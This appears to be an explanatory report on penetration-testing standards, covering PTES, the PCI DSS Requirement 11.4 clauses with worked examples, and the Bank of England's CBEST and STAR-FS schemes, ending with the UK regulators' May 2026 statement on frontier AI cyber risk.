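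Training and paperwork provide better evidence. A US government catalogue of security courses lists Cybrary's *Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES)*, and an online FutureLearn course teaches the standard's main steps. *Security assessment report template* credits PTES for the division between executive summary and technical report. When someone on a testers' mailing list asked for a sample contract, Haywood (2012), in *Sample Contracts for Pen Testing*, recommended the standard's pre-engagement section but noted that it was not a contract.

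These uses draw mainly on the parts about planning and reporting, which are less dated than the exploits. But a contract that only requires a test "in accordance with PTES" gives the client little to enforce, because much of the text is advice and even the version number is uncertain. The Art of Service has rewritten PTES as 18 controls for organisations that buy or audit tests. A client could do the same on a smaller scale by copying particular duties into the contract, such as listing the machines that resisted attack, reversing every change and proving that the data was destroyed.

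## PCI DSS: penetration testing as a condition of handling card payments

The contract that lets a business take card payments also requires penetration testing, whereas clients can choose whether to put PTES in a contract. The rules are in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. The standard has twelve groups of requirements for protecting card data, and the eleventh, on regular testing of systems and networks, includes penetration testing.

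American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the Council in 2006, two years after the first version of the standard. Schellman's *PCI Compliance FAQ* (2022), a page by an assessment firm, also lists UnionPay among the participating brands.

### Who imposes the rules and who checks them

The Council writes the standard, but the card brands and acquirers (the banks that handle card payments for merchants) enforce it. The brands and acquirers also decide who has to comply and what proof to require. A shop usually first learns of the rules from its acquirer. Barclaycard's *Frequently asked questions about PCI DSS*, for example, describes compliance as mandatory for every business that takes card payments. The standard also covers card issuers, payment processors and any company whose services could affect the security of card data, such as a hosting firm.

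A business proves compliance through either an outside assessment or a self-assessment questionnaire, depending on what its acquirer or the card brands demand. For an outside assessment, it hires a Qualified Security Assessor, whose firm has agreed to the Council's rules for assessors, to examine it and write a Report on Compliance. In both cases it also completes an Attestation of Compliance, which it can show to customers without revealing how its security works. Many merchant banks want this proof every year, according to SecurityMetrics' *The Ultimate Guide to PCI 3.0 Changes*.

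Some questionnaires contain only part of the standard. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Public Knowledge Base* (2026) explains that merchants who outsource all payment processing still need external vulnerability scans, because an attacker could compromise the merchant's own web page.

The assessor examines documents and data, observes people and systems, and interviews staff, but does not attack anything herself. For a penetration test, she reads the scope of work and the results, and checks whether the tester was qualified and independent. The quality of the tester's report therefore limits how well she can judge the test.

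### How the testing rule grew

The early rule required network-layer and application-layer tests once a year and after any significant upgrade. A network-layer test covers machines, their operating systems and the services they run, and an application-layer test covers software such as a shopping website. In 2008 the PCI Security Standards Council published a supplement, *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing*, which briefly explained how a penetration test differs from a vulnerability assessment. In *New Penetration Testing Requirements Explained*, SecurityMetrics criticises the supplement as so general that firms could still disagree about what a penetration test was.

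Version 3.0 of PCI DSS, published in November 2013, required businesses to have a documented penetration-testing methodology. The PCI Security Standards Council published its *Penetration Testing Guidance* in 2015 and revised it in 2017. The guidance is advice and does not change the standard.

Version 3.2 (2016) changed one kind of test for service providers from yearly to every six months. The change became compulsory on 1 February 2018, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS Requirement 11.3.4.1 impact timing of penetration tests*.

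In version 4.0 (2022), penetration testing moved from Requirement 11.3 to 11.4, and 11.3 now covers vulnerability scans. An older testing contract that cites only "Requirement 11.3" may point to the wrong duty. The current version, 4.0.1, was published in June 2024 and neither added nor removed requirements, as Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* explains. Some requirements introduced in version 4.0 were only best practice until 31 March 2025, after which they became mandatory. Two of them concern penetration testing at companies that host many customers on shared systems.

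The PCI Security Standards Council has not published a version 4.1, although some vendors' pages refer to one. The Council's *Request for Comments* invited feedback on version 4.0.1 from 3 June to 20 July 2026, as the first step towards the next version. Digital Transactions reported that when the Council was drafting version 4.0, its policy was to hold at least two rounds of comments before a major revision and one before a minor one.

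### The clauses in outline

Requirement 11.4 has seven clauses. An appendix for shared hosting adds another.

| Clause | Who must follow it | Duty | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4.1 | Any business assessed on Requirement 11.4 | Define, document and use a testing methodology | None stated |
| 11.4.2 | The same | Internal penetration test | 12 months, and after significant change |
| 11.4.3 | The same | External penetration test | 12 months, and after significant change |
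| 11.4.4 | The same | Correct what the test found, then test again | After each test with such findings |
| 11.4.5 | Businesses that use segmentation | Test the segmentation | 12 months, and after any change to it |
| 11.4.6 | Service providers that use segmentation | Test the segmentation | Six months, and after any change to it |
| 11.4.7 | Multi-tenant service providers | Support customers' external tests | None stated |
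| A1.1.4 | Multi-tenant service providers | Test the separation between customers | Six months |

### The methodology (11.4.1)

The first clause applies to the tested business rather than the testing firm. A shop that hires testers still needs its own written methodology, which has to include:

- penetration-testing approaches that the industry accepts
- the whole perimeter of the cardholder data environment (CDE), meaning the people, processes and systems that handle card data and the systems connected to them, as well as other critical systems
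- tests from inside and outside the network
- tests of any segmentation, or other measure that keeps systems out of scope
- application-layer tests for at least the software flaws that the standard lists in Requirement 6.2.4
- network-layer tests of operating systems and everything that supports the network
- a review of threats and vulnerabilities from the past 12 months
- a documented way to assess and deal with the risks found
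- keeping the results, and records of the repairs, for at least 12 months

PCI DSS names two accepted approaches, the *Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* and the testing programmes of the Open Web Application Security Project. NIST SP 800-115 and PTES appear only in the Council's guidance. An organisation can also combine sources. For example, the University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard* requires testers to follow both SP 800-115 and the Council's guidance.

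These elements determine what a test covers but set few requirements for how much effort the tester makes. The business has to define a methodology that includes all nine, and the assessor checks that they are there. No clause sets a minimum number of days or a level of skill, so two shops with similar networks could both comply after very different amounts of work.

### Internal and external tests (11.4.2 and 11.4.3)

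An external test starts from the internet and covers the exposed perimeter and critical systems that outsiders can reach. An internal test simulates an attack by a dishonest employee, or by an intruder who has already got past the perimeter. The tester has to work both inside the CDE and from the company's other networks into it. The PCI Security Standards Council expects internal tests to find not only flaws but also machines nobody knew about, whose presence would show that the company does not control changes to its network properly.

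If the company in the earlier website example stored card numbers in its customer database, the external test would cover the web server, and the internal test would cover routes to the database from office computers. The server's file-upload component is purchased software, and the Council advises that such products don't usually need an application-layer test, because the company isn't responsible for their source code. The tester should still check that the company has configured the component securely and installed current updates, and this check would reveal the outdated version.

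The Council holds that nobody can pass or fail a penetration test. In its view, a test that finds nothing is usually a sign of poor testing and weak evidence that the company is secure. This is hard to reconcile with its own guidance, which lists "No compromise of the target systems" as a possible success criterion and includes an example of an external test with nothing notable to report. A small shop whose only public service is a well-configured remote-access connection may have very little for a tester to find.

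PCI DSS requires penetration tests to be no more than 12 months apart, so a company cannot test in January one year and December the next. A late test can still meet the requirement if the company followed a documented process to detect the delay, find the reason and complete the test as soon as possible. A company that forgot to test has not met the requirement. It must set up such a process, return to its schedule and show that it has carried out the test.

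### What counts as a significant change

A significant change requires a new test even if the last one was a month ago. In 2017 the Council did not define "significant change" because networks differ so much. It suggested only that a change might be significant if it could affect network security or give access to card data.

Version 4.0.1 is more specific. It lists six kinds of change that a business must at least consider:

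- new hardware, software or networking equipment in the CDE
- replacements or major upgrades there
- changes in how card data flows or where the business stores it
- changes to the boundary of the CDE or the scope of the assessment
- changes to supporting systems, such as those for logging and monitoring
- changes of outside supplier, or in what a supplier provides

The business still decides whether a change on the list is significant. Replacing the upload component with a rival product would be on the list, but a routine update to it might not be. A company that changes its website every week has an incentive to call most changes minor, but an assessor can at least use the list to ask about specific ones.

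### Who may do the testing

The tester may be an employee or an outsider, and does not need to be a Qualified Security Assessor. She must be qualified and organisationally independent, which the Council explains as separate from the management of the target systems. The administrator who runs the company's web server could not test it, but a colleague in a different department could. The firm that carries out the PCI DSS assessment may also do the penetration test, unless it helped to install, maintain or support the systems. Requirement 11.4 therefore does not rule out an assessor reviewing her own firm's test.

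PCI DSS does not require testers to hold a particular certificate. The guidance mentions several, including those from CREST and the UK's CHECK scheme, but the Council does not endorse any of them. The guidance suggests asking how long the tester has worked in the field, whether she has tested organisations of similar size, and which of the company's technologies she knows. A first-year tester is acceptable if she has had suitable training and her firm checks her work.

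### Correction and retest (11.4.4)

A business has to correct the exploitable vulnerabilities and security weaknesses that a test finds, in line with its own ranking of risks. The testers then repeat the test to confirm that the corrections worked. This is stricter than SP 800-115, under which the responsible staff may sign a statement instead. The Council does not count a requirement as met while a repair or other control is only scheduled.

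The clause sets no deadline in days. The guidance recommends repairs within "a reasonable period", and in its example an online clothing retailer fixes every high- and medium-severity flaw within 90 days. If repairs take so long that the systems change, the business may need an entirely new test. The Council also warns against fixing only the reported instance of a flaw, since a coding error on one page of a website often exists on others.

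A business can comply with PCI DSS without fixing every serious finding, because the card industry's contract protects card data. A shop might comply even if an attack could stop it from trading for a week. In the clothing retailer example, the testers found that an attacker could overwhelm the website with slow requests, and that the backup site had no intrusion prevention. The Council treats both as serious problems for a retailer but irrelevant to PCI DSS, so the client could get a clean report without fixing them. In the hosting company example, weak passwords on out-of-scope servers did not affect compliance.

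### Segmentation and its tests (11.4.5 and 11.4.6)

Segmentation is optional, but on a "flat network", where nothing separates the payment systems from the rest, every machine is in scope and must meet the standard. A business can reduce the scope by putting the payment systems behind a firewall. A machine is out of scope only if it couldn't affect the security of card data even if an attacker took it over.

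This gives businesses a strong financial reason to claim that their networks are separate, and the segmentation test checks that claim. The tester connects to a supposedly out-of-scope network and looks for machines and open services in the CDE. She must cover every segmentation method in use and confirm that each one isolates the CDE from all out-of-scope systems. Any change to the segmentation requires a new test.

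For very large networks, the Council lets the tester examine a representative sample of segments, as long as she tests each type of segmentation. Sampling can miss one misconfigured firewall among hundreds of correct ones.

Service providers must test twice as often because they tend to hold more card data and have larger networks that change more often. An intruder who breaks into one may also reach many of its customers. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025) confirms that tests must be no more than six months apart.

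### A shop network that reaches the payment systems

The Council's guidance gives the example of an invented retailer, Green Clothing, which has six identical shops and a head office. Each shop has two networks separated by a firewall. The payment network has two card terminals and a server, and the general network has the manager's computer and a server for security-camera recordings. At head office, three computers on a management network administer the payment servers, and four more are on a general office network.

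The retailer considers both kinds of general network out of scope. That leaves three machines in each shop, 18 in all, plus the three management computers, which are in scope because they can log in to the payment servers. The total is 21 machines, not counting firewalls and other network equipment.

The tester works on two of the six shops, since all have the same configuration, and assumes that any flaw she finds exists in the other four. She scans the payment network's addresses from each shop's general network and from the general office network. The scans support the retailer's claim only if they find no way through. The management network is allowed to access the payment network, so she gives it a full penetration test instead of a segmentation check.

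The scans from the shop side get through because someone has configured the firewall to allow all traffic from the general network to the payment network. The tester then finds that an application on the payment server still accepts its default login, which gives her administrator access. An intruder who tricked the manager into opening a malicious attachment could follow the same route.

The retailer can now either block the access or commission a full network-layer test to find out how far the access goes and how it affects the scope. If it left the firewall open, the manager's computer and the camera server would count as part of the CDE, because the Council's definition includes systems with unrestricted connections to those that handle card data. With two such machines in each of six shops, the number in scope would rise from 21 to 33.

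The 12 extra machines would have to meet the standard's rules on updates, logging, malware protection and regular scans, which could be difficult for an old camera server. Head office also has a permanent connection to the shops, used partly to view camera recordings, so the retailer would have to check which office computers can reach the camera servers, and the scope might grow further.

Green Clothing fixes the firewall and the default login, and the tester checks both again. The firewall fix needs a new test both because it corrects a finding and because it changes the segmentation. The tester should scan from the general network again to confirm that the payment network is closed, rather than only read the new firewall settings as an auditor would.

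### Shared hosting (11.4.7 and A1.1.4)

A multi-tenant service provider is a company whose customers share servers, software or databases, as in most cloud services. This excludes companies that only rent out space and power in a data centre. Shared systems are awkward to test because an attack on one customer's website could disturb another's. The PCI Security Standards Council still doesn't let providers ban penetration tests altogether, since a ban would leave customers unable to find their own weaknesses.

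Under clause 11.4.7, the provider must either give customers prompt access to run their own external tests or show them evidence that the infrastructure they use has been tested and that the provider has corrected the flaws. The provider may black out parts of the results, as long as customers can still see that the test met every element of clauses 11.4.3 and 11.4.4. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, takes the first option for some of its products. Its *Internal and external penetration testing* states that customers may test permitted services without prior approval.

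Under SP 800-115 and PTES, the tester must ask the host's permission, and the host can refuse. Clause 11.4.7 of PCI DSS requires the hosts it covers to either allow the test or offer an alternative. This is only a contractual duty, so a tester should still get the host's written consent before attacking anything.

Clause A1.1.4 requires the provider to have the barriers between customers tested every six months, in addition to the segmentation tests under 11.4.6. The Council suggests setting up temporary mock customer accounts and trying to break into one from another, and then from the internet. Using mock accounts avoids putting real customers' data at risk.

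### The customised approach

Since version 4.0, PCI DSS has let a business meet most requirements in its own way if it achieves the stated objective. The Council intends this "customized approach" for organisations with mature risk management. Their measures must protect card data at least as well as the standard ones, and the assessor must design procedures to test them. The approach is separate from compensating controls, which are substitute measures a business can use when a documented technical or business reason prevents it from meeting a requirement. The Council issued new guidance on both in June 2026, according to a list of posts on the web page for *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026).

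The objective for internal and external tests requires testing as often as necessary to deal with new threats and to prevent significant changes from introducing unknown flaws, but it does not mention 12 months. A company that tests part of its network every month might argue that this is better than one large yearly test. The objective for the methodology is less flexible, because it calls for attacks by "a competent manual attacker", which a company would struggle to achieve with automated tools alone.

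### What the Council's guidance adds

The guidance lists questions for the rules of engagement. Many overlap with the template in SP 800-115, but some go further. For instance, if the tester reports her progress during the test, the parties need to agree whether the company will act on the information or leave its systems as they are.

The parties should also decide when the test is over. In the clothing retailer example, they agree that the tester can stop once she has extracted data from either database or can run commands on any web server. This protects live systems, but she might stop after finding one way in, without looking for others.

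The PCI Security Standards Council prefers white-box or grey-box tests. It recommends configuring defences such as intrusion prevention not to block the tester, because the test is meant to show whether the underlying services are secure if those defences fail. A PCI DSS test can therefore reveal very little about whether the company would notice and stop a real attack. Testing whether employees can be tricked is optional, though a company that leaves it out may want to record why, especially if criminals have tried to trick its employees in the past year.

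If the tester reaches card data, she should tell the company immediately and record exactly what she saw and how she reached it. She should not copy a whole database to her own machine, and she should securely erase any card data she holds when the work ends. The Council recommends that testers keep their other evidence for a time after the test, whereas some organisations following SP 800-115 let outside testers keep nothing.

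The guidance suggests that the report include a summary, the scope, the method, any restrictions on the test, what the tester did, the segmentation results, the findings and instructions for cleaning up. A bare list of vulnerabilities does not meet the purpose of the test. A checklist helps the client or assessor see whether the report has evidence of the tester's independence, the limits on her work and her attempts to exploit what she found. Each item has boxes for yes and no and a space for the page number. A report on a shallow test could still get a yes on every line, and the Council warns that the checklist is no substitute for reading the report thoroughly.

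## CBEST (2014 onwards): the Bank of England makes testing part of supervision

PCI DSS protects card data, so a bank can meet every requirement without knowing whether an attack could stop it making payments. The Bank of England is mainly concerned with whether payments continue. It supervises banks, insurers and financial market infrastructures such as payment systems and clearing houses, and if one of them stops working, others may be unable to pay what they owe. In June 2013 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, recommended a programme to improve and test the core firms' resilience to cyber attack.

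The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, started with a questionnaire. In *Managing cyber risk*, the speech that launched CBEST, Gracie (2014) acknowledged that firms were assessing themselves and that the authorities still needed to know how the answers compared with reality. He also pointed out that defending against cyber attack is "not a game against nature". Unlike a flood, an attacker can choose the weakest bank and adapt to its defences. Some attackers will get in, so a firm has to be able to find them inside its network as well as keep them out.

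Under CBEST, skilled testers attacked a firm's live production systems, using scenarios built from intelligence about the criminals or states most likely to target that firm. Ian Glover, then president of CREST, told ITPro for *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework* that existing tests gave good assurance against traditional attacks but did not deal with more sophisticated attacks on critical assets. CREST was helping to design the new accreditation, so it had an interest in the scheme. According to the Bank of England's press release (2014), commercial threat-intelligence firms faced accreditation standards with enforceable codes of conduct for the first time.

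### From invitation to supervisory tool

Participation was voluntary in 2014. The current rules are in the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a 2024 implementation guide that was still the latest edition in May 2026. The Bank still calls the opening letter a request, but under its table of responsibilities, the regulator alone decides whether a firm undergoes CBEST. The regulator may be the Bank, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the FCA or a combination of them.

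Most tests are part of the regulators' normal supervisory cycle. A firm can also ask for one, or a regulator can request one after an incident to check that the repairs worked.

The method has changed too. In the Bank of England's *CBEST Intelligence-Led Testing* (2016), testers attacked from outside the firm, and the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ reviewed the intelligence reports for some firms. The 2024 edition has no GCHQ review and requires the parties always to consider attacks by dishonest employees and attacks through suppliers. The average project took six or seven months in 2016 and now takes nine to 12.

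### The four phases

| Phase | Indicative length | What it starts from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 6 weeks | The regulator's letter | A control group, an agreed scope, a project plan, and contracts with accredited firms |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | The scope and background information from the firm | A targeting report, a threat intelligence report and a draft test plan |
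| Penetration testing | 14 weeks | The intelligence reports and draft plan | A final test plan, a risk plan, a test report and two capability assessments |
| Closure | 4 weeks | The reports and assessments | A remediation plan and a record of the testers' feedback on the process |

These lengths add up to 34 weeks, or just under eight months, so the average project takes longer than the indicative timetable. Hiring the testers is a common source of variation. The Bank warns firms not to cut the test short to fit the timetable. If the agreed scope needs more than 14 weeks of testing, the firm has to plan for it.

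The initiation phase begins with the letter, after which the firm has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. It then appoints the control group, the few people in the firm who know about the test and can halt it. They agree the scope with the regulator and hire specialists in intelligence and specialists in penetration testing.

In the next phase, the intelligence provider researches the firm as an attacker would. It produces a targeting report, which covers exposed systems, people and leaked information, and a threat intelligence report, which covers who might attack the firm and how. The research is a grey-box exercise. The firm gives the provider an outline of its systems, suppliers and recent incidents, because the provider has less time than a real attacker and has to obey the law.

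If the provider finds a weakness too serious to wait for the test, it must tell the control group immediately. The firm can then fix the weakness, provided it informs the regulator. The testers can later simulate the weakness so that the early fix does not spoil the exercise.

Near the end of the phase, the regulator holds a three-hour workshop to examine the intelligence and the draft test plan, and it needs the reports at least a week beforehand. The testers then finalise the plan and carry out the attack, usually reporting progress to the control group and the regulator every week. Their draft report is generally due within two weeks of the end of the test.

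### Following the golden thread

The Bank requires a link, which it calls the "golden thread", from the firm's role in the economy to each thing the testers do. CBEST defines a test's scope in terms of important business services. These are services that the firm provides to others and whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients, threaten the firm's soundness, or endanger policyholders, orderly markets or the stability of the UK financial system.

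Suppose that a bank pays salaries on behalf of several thousand employers, each of which uploads a payroll file every month.

1. **Important business service.** The regulator identifies salary payments as the service to test.
2. **System.** The control group proposes the gateway, a server where the payroll files wait until the bank processes them. It has to support the choice with an assessment of what would happen if an attacker compromised the gateway.
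3. **Compromise action.** The regulator and the control group agree on an attack against integrity, in which the intruder changes account numbers in a waiting file so that salaries go to the wrong people. They could also have chosen confidentiality (copying the files) or availability (blocking them).
4. **Threat scenario.** The intelligence provider identifies a criminal gang that has recently broken into banks through their software suppliers. It also finds that an engineer at one supplier has mentioned this bank's gateway online. In the scenario, the gang takes over the engineer's support account.
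5. **Test step.** The testers use the support account to reach the gateway and change one account number in a dummy file, which the control group has placed there. The changed number is the "flag" they have to capture.
6. **Finding.** The support account could edit waiting files, although the engineer only needed to read error logs. The gateway raised an alert, but the bank's security staff dismissed it as routine maintenance.

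The bank can trace each finding back to a known gang and a service that its own regulator considers important, so the finding is hard to dismiss as far-fetched. Without that link, testers might spend their 14 weeks breaking into whatever was easiest.

The fourth step has a weakness. The provider concentrates on probable attacks rather than every theoretically possible one, so the test plan may omit a plausible attack that nobody has seen. The testers record promising routes outside the scope, and the Bank encourages firms to test them later.

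Some attacks, such as flooding a website with traffic or breaking into a building, are too dangerous or fall outside CBEST. For a destructive attack, the control group may let the testers get far enough to do the damage, then stop them. The bank then learns that an intruder could get that far, but not how well it would cope with the damage.

### Who knows, and who can stop it

The control group should consist of senior people at the top of the firm's chain for reporting security incidents. In the payroll example, an analyst might want to shut down the gateway or call the police, but a control group member would hear about it first and could work out whether the testers had caused the alarm. The group usually has only one expert for each system in the test, and the firm needs the regulator's approval to add or remove anyone.

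Nobody in the firm outside the control group should know about the test. If the control group even suspects that someone else has found out, it must tell the regulator immediately. The project has a code name unrelated to the firm's name, so a lost document or misdirected email does not reveal which bank has a vulnerable gateway.

The control group can order a temporary halt at any time if it fears damage to a system or disruption of a service. Before testing begins, it assesses the risks and agrees with the testers on how to raise problems. CBEST specifies who can halt a test, a decision the NIST template leaves to the parties. CBEST does not set numerical limits, such as how many minutes of disruption should trigger a halt.

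The testers also need permission to attack any system that a supplier owns. The supplier in the payroll example may therefore need a representative in the control group, who will have to keep the test secret from colleagues.

Both specialist firms need CBEST accreditation and must belong to CREST. They also have to employ people who have passed particular CREST examinations:

- The Certified Threat Intelligence Manager leads the intelligence work.
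- The Certified Simulated Attack Manager runs the penetration test and manages the risks to live systems.
- The Certified Simulated Attack Specialist has extensive experience of simulated attack techniques.

These people sign off the main activities and reports. A bank undergoing CBEST therefore has far fewer testers to choose from than a client under PTES or PCI DSS, but it can check their credentials.

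### Reporting a client to its regulator

A firm has reason to want a flattering CBEST result because its supervisor will see it. Knowles and colleagues found clients of the UK's CHECK scheme narrowing the scope of their tests for a similar reason. CBEST limits this partly by having the regulator identify the services to test.

It also requires each side to report misconduct by the other. The firm must report testers to CREST if they try to manipulate the process or the results, and must tell the regulator if it suspects them of using underqualified staff. The testers must report the firm to the regulator if they suspect it of manipulating the test. The Bank's examples of such manipulation are leaving out vulnerable or important systems, warning the security staff or system owners, altering the final reports, and pressing the testers for a positive outcome.

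It is unclear how often anyone uses this duty. The firm chooses and pays its testers, so a provider that reports a client may lose that client and worry others. A provider that stays silent could lose its accreditation, and the regulator attends enough of the meetings to notice some problems. But if someone quietly warned the security team, it would be hard for anyone outside the bank to prove it.

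### Helping testers who are stuck

If the testers spend most of their time failing to get past the first defence, the bank learns nothing about the ones behind it. CBEST therefore allows a leg-up, also called de-chaining, in which the control group helps the testers past one stage so they can attempt the next.

Suppose the payroll attack has three stages: the testers take over the engineer's account, use it to reach the gateway, and alter a file before anyone stops them. If the chances of success are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each assuming the previous stage worked, the testers will reach the third stage in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of unaided attempts and complete it in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%.

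Nine in ten unaided tests would therefore never reach the controls on the payroll files. The bank would also learn very little about those controls from an unsuccessful test. Even if they were so poor that the third stage had a 0.8 chance of success, an unaided test would fail 92% of the time, compared with 99% if they were good.

Now suppose the control group gives the testers an account that can already reach the gateway. The testers attempt the third stage in every test, and fail 20% of the time if the controls are poor or 90% of the time if the controls are good. A failure is now four and a half times as likely with good controls as with poor ones. One test is still not conclusive, but it provides useful evidence.

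The leg-up makes the result easier to misread. A board member who learns only that the testers altered a payroll file may think that any outsider could do the same, although the whole route had a 1% chance of success in this example. The testers therefore have to record the help in their report. The 1% is not negligible either, because an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts without being caught would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

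The test plan sets out the possible leg-ups for each step, when the testers may ask for them and how long each should take. The regulator has to agree to this help. Early planning is particularly important for a dishonest-employee scenario, which may need a real user profile and a working company laptop that will not arouse suspicion.

### What the report must contain

At a minimum, the penetration test report includes:

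- an executive summary for the board and senior executives
- an executive summary for technical leaders, such as the chief information officer
- the results for each scenario and target action in scope
- a summary of the findings
- a detailed description of the findings, with recommendations
- an account of how far the testers progressed through each stage of each scenario

The last item helps the reader interpret a failure. If the testers never took over the engineer's account, the gateway's defences remain untested, but if they reached the gateway and could not alter the file, they have found a control that works. At the review workshop, the testers also say what they think they could have achieved with more time and resources. This is a judgement rather than a test result, but it partly makes up for the test having a deadline that a real attacker would not have.

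Before the regulator receives the report, the firm removes personal information and technical evidence such as staff names, internet addresses, server names and commands. In the example, the regulator would learn that a supplier's account could alter payroll files, but not the name of the account or server. If the regulator's copy were stolen, it would be much less useful for attacking the bank.

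The Bank also tells firms not to redact reports unnecessarily. Standard contract clauses let the regulator ask for every draft and final document, which makes it harder for a firm to soften the findings between versions. These rules conflict, and someone still has to decide whether a technical detail is a security risk or part of the explanation.

### Two assessments of the defenders

A successful attack shows that the defences failed once. CBEST also includes two assessments of the people and processes behind them.

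The Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment measures how well the firm collects and uses information about attackers. The firm scores itself against a set of indicators and supplies evidence. A certified manager from the intelligence provider then challenges the scores, drawing on experience of similar firms. In 2016 the assessment took place before the penetration test. The Bank now recommends doing it afterwards, because questions about threat intelligence might alert staff to the test.

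The Detection and Response Capability Assessment covers how well the firm noticed and responded to the attack. The penetration testers interview the security staff after the test and use numerical and descriptive indicators. In the payroll example, they would want to know why someone dismissed the alert as maintenance, and whether an alert from a different supplier's account would be dismissed too. The regulator should receive the assessment within two weeks of the end of testing.

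The firm cannot vet either result before the regulator sees it. Both assessments still depend partly on what the firm's staff say, and the provider that carried out the attack also judges the response to it. The provider knows exactly what the defenders missed, but it may have an interest in presenting its attack as hard to detect.

### A remediation plan instead of a pass mark

The Bank of England says CBEST is not a pass-or-fail test. A pass would be hard to interpret, because a bank might keep the testers out if its defences were excellent, if the testers ran out of time, or if the scenario did not target its weaknesses. If banks could fail, they would also have more reason to keep the scope of the test small.

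The firm instead writes a remediation plan, which the regulator reviews and comments on. For the payroll bank, the first repair would be to remove the support account's ability to edit files. The plan must also address longer-term weaknesses and parts of the bank that the test did not cover, which might mean reviewing every supplier's access and changing how staff handle alerts during maintenance. It sets out the risk to the business and how the board, senior managers and technical staff will oversee the work.

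The intelligence provider and testers then meet the regulator to discuss how the process went. Supervisors track the repairs for six to 12 months, or longer, and the firm formally confirms when each one is finished. CBEST relies on this supervision instead of the retest that PCI DSS requires after repairs, though the regulator can request another test if it has doubts after an incident.

CBEST has no pass or fail result, but serious findings can still have consequences for a bank, because the regulator uses the results to form a view of the firm's cyber security. Other firms can learn from anonymised findings in annual reports such as the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*.

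### The minimum criteria

Annex A of the guide lists what a test needs to count as CBEST:

- The firm manages the test with the regulator's guidance, and all parties understand their roles.
- Supervisors can oversee the results and remediation plans throughout the process.
- The scope covers the people, processes, services and technology that support important business services.
- The intelligence provider and testers are accredited and employ people with the required qualifications.
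- The length of the test is proportionate to its scope.
- An external accredited provider supplies current and credible threat intelligence.
- The testers attack the systems in actual use, and the firm's wider corporate network, except where law or ethics prevents it.
- The test covers the supporting systems from end to end, apart from any agreed leg-ups.
- The scenarios test the perimeter, internal controls, and points where traffic enters or leaves.
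- The reports and other outputs have the required minimum content.
- The firm shares the reports with all relevant regulators as required.
- The parties hold a debrief.

These criteria matter most when a bank operates in several countries and wants one test to satisfy more than one regulator. The authorities can agree to use another framework, such as TIBER-EU, which borrowed much of CBEST's design. However, the UK regulators will recognise the result as CBEST only if it meets Annex A.

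The list omits secrecy, although the guide elsewhere makes the control group responsible for it. It includes the firm in the debrief, but the description of the closure phase limits that meeting to the regulator and the specialist firms. The word "proportionate" leaves the length of the test to negotiation, as do most other documents on penetration testing.

### STAR-FS: a lighter version

CBEST takes a lot of a regulator's time, which limits how many firms can undergo it. In March 2024 the UK authorities and CREST launched STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack and Response assessments for Financial Services) for less systemically important firms (CREST, *Launch of STAR-FS brings greater resilience to financial services sector*, 2024). The Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024) keeps CBEST's four phases and golden thread but gives the firm much more control.

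| | CBEST | STAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Regulator | Firm |
| Who identifies the important business services | Regulator | Firm |
| Indicative length | 34 weeks | 18 to 24 weeks |
| Penetration testing phase | 14 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Capability assessments | Required | Optional |
| Who agrees to a leg-up | Firm, testers and regulator | Firm and testers |
| Where testers report manipulation by the firm | Regulator | CREST |
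| What the regulator normally receives | Redacted reports, both assessments and the remediation plan | Three executive summaries and the remediation plan |

A STAR-FS test must include at least two scenarios and still runs on live systems. The testers need experience in financial services. MDSec, a firm that sells these tests, puts the minimum at 2,250 hours and three references from the sector.

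The regulator can recognise a firm's self-initiated test as a supervisory assessment only if the firm notifies the regulator, gives it a chance to comment on the scope and sends it the remediation plan. The regulator may also ask for the full reports. If the firm disagrees with the findings, it can add caveats to them before the regulator sees them.

The smaller commitment should let more firms learn from a realistic attack. According to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*, STAR-FS gives more independent assurance than firms' own testing programmes usually do. But a firm that picks the services, oversees the test and sends only summaries has more chances to hide a weakness than under CBEST. The shorter testing phase also makes the team more likely to need a leg-up or leave the later stages untested. The Bank also still uses CQUEST, a 50-question self-assessment.

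The STAR-FS guide explains that the scope lists the critical systems the testers should aim for. It does not limit where they can go, though a reader who knows PCI DSS could easily assume it does. In the payroll example, the testers might pass through an ordinary office computer that is not on the list. A bank that wants to put parts of its network off limits has to raise this separately when planning the attack.

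### Frontier AI and the May 2026 statement

On 15 May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They said that current models' cyber capabilities already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at higher speed, greater scale and lower cost. They asked regulated firms to take several steps:

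- Boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to set strategy, and spending should reflect the added danger from old systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should also consider whether they have suitable insurance.
- Firms should be able to assess and repair vulnerabilities faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate, while controlling the risk that the repairs themselves cause problems.
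- They should know which outside services and software they depend on, including open-source software, and be ready to repair many flaws reported by third parties.
- They should limit what an AI-driven attacker could reach through good control of access, networks and data, and consider automated and AI-enabled defences.
- They should be able to respond to disruption and recover from it quickly.

The statement includes no request for firms to commission a penetration test. According to a footnote, it brings together existing messages and is not intended to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, nevertheless treats the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules.

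If the regulators are right about the speed of these models, parts of CBEST may need to move faster. A year-long remediation plan is reasonable for redesigning supplier access, but too slow for a flaw that an attacker could find and use within days. Threat intelligence could also go out of date sooner. A gang that the provider judged in January to be too unskilled to reach the gateway might have the tools to do it by the time the testers start in April.

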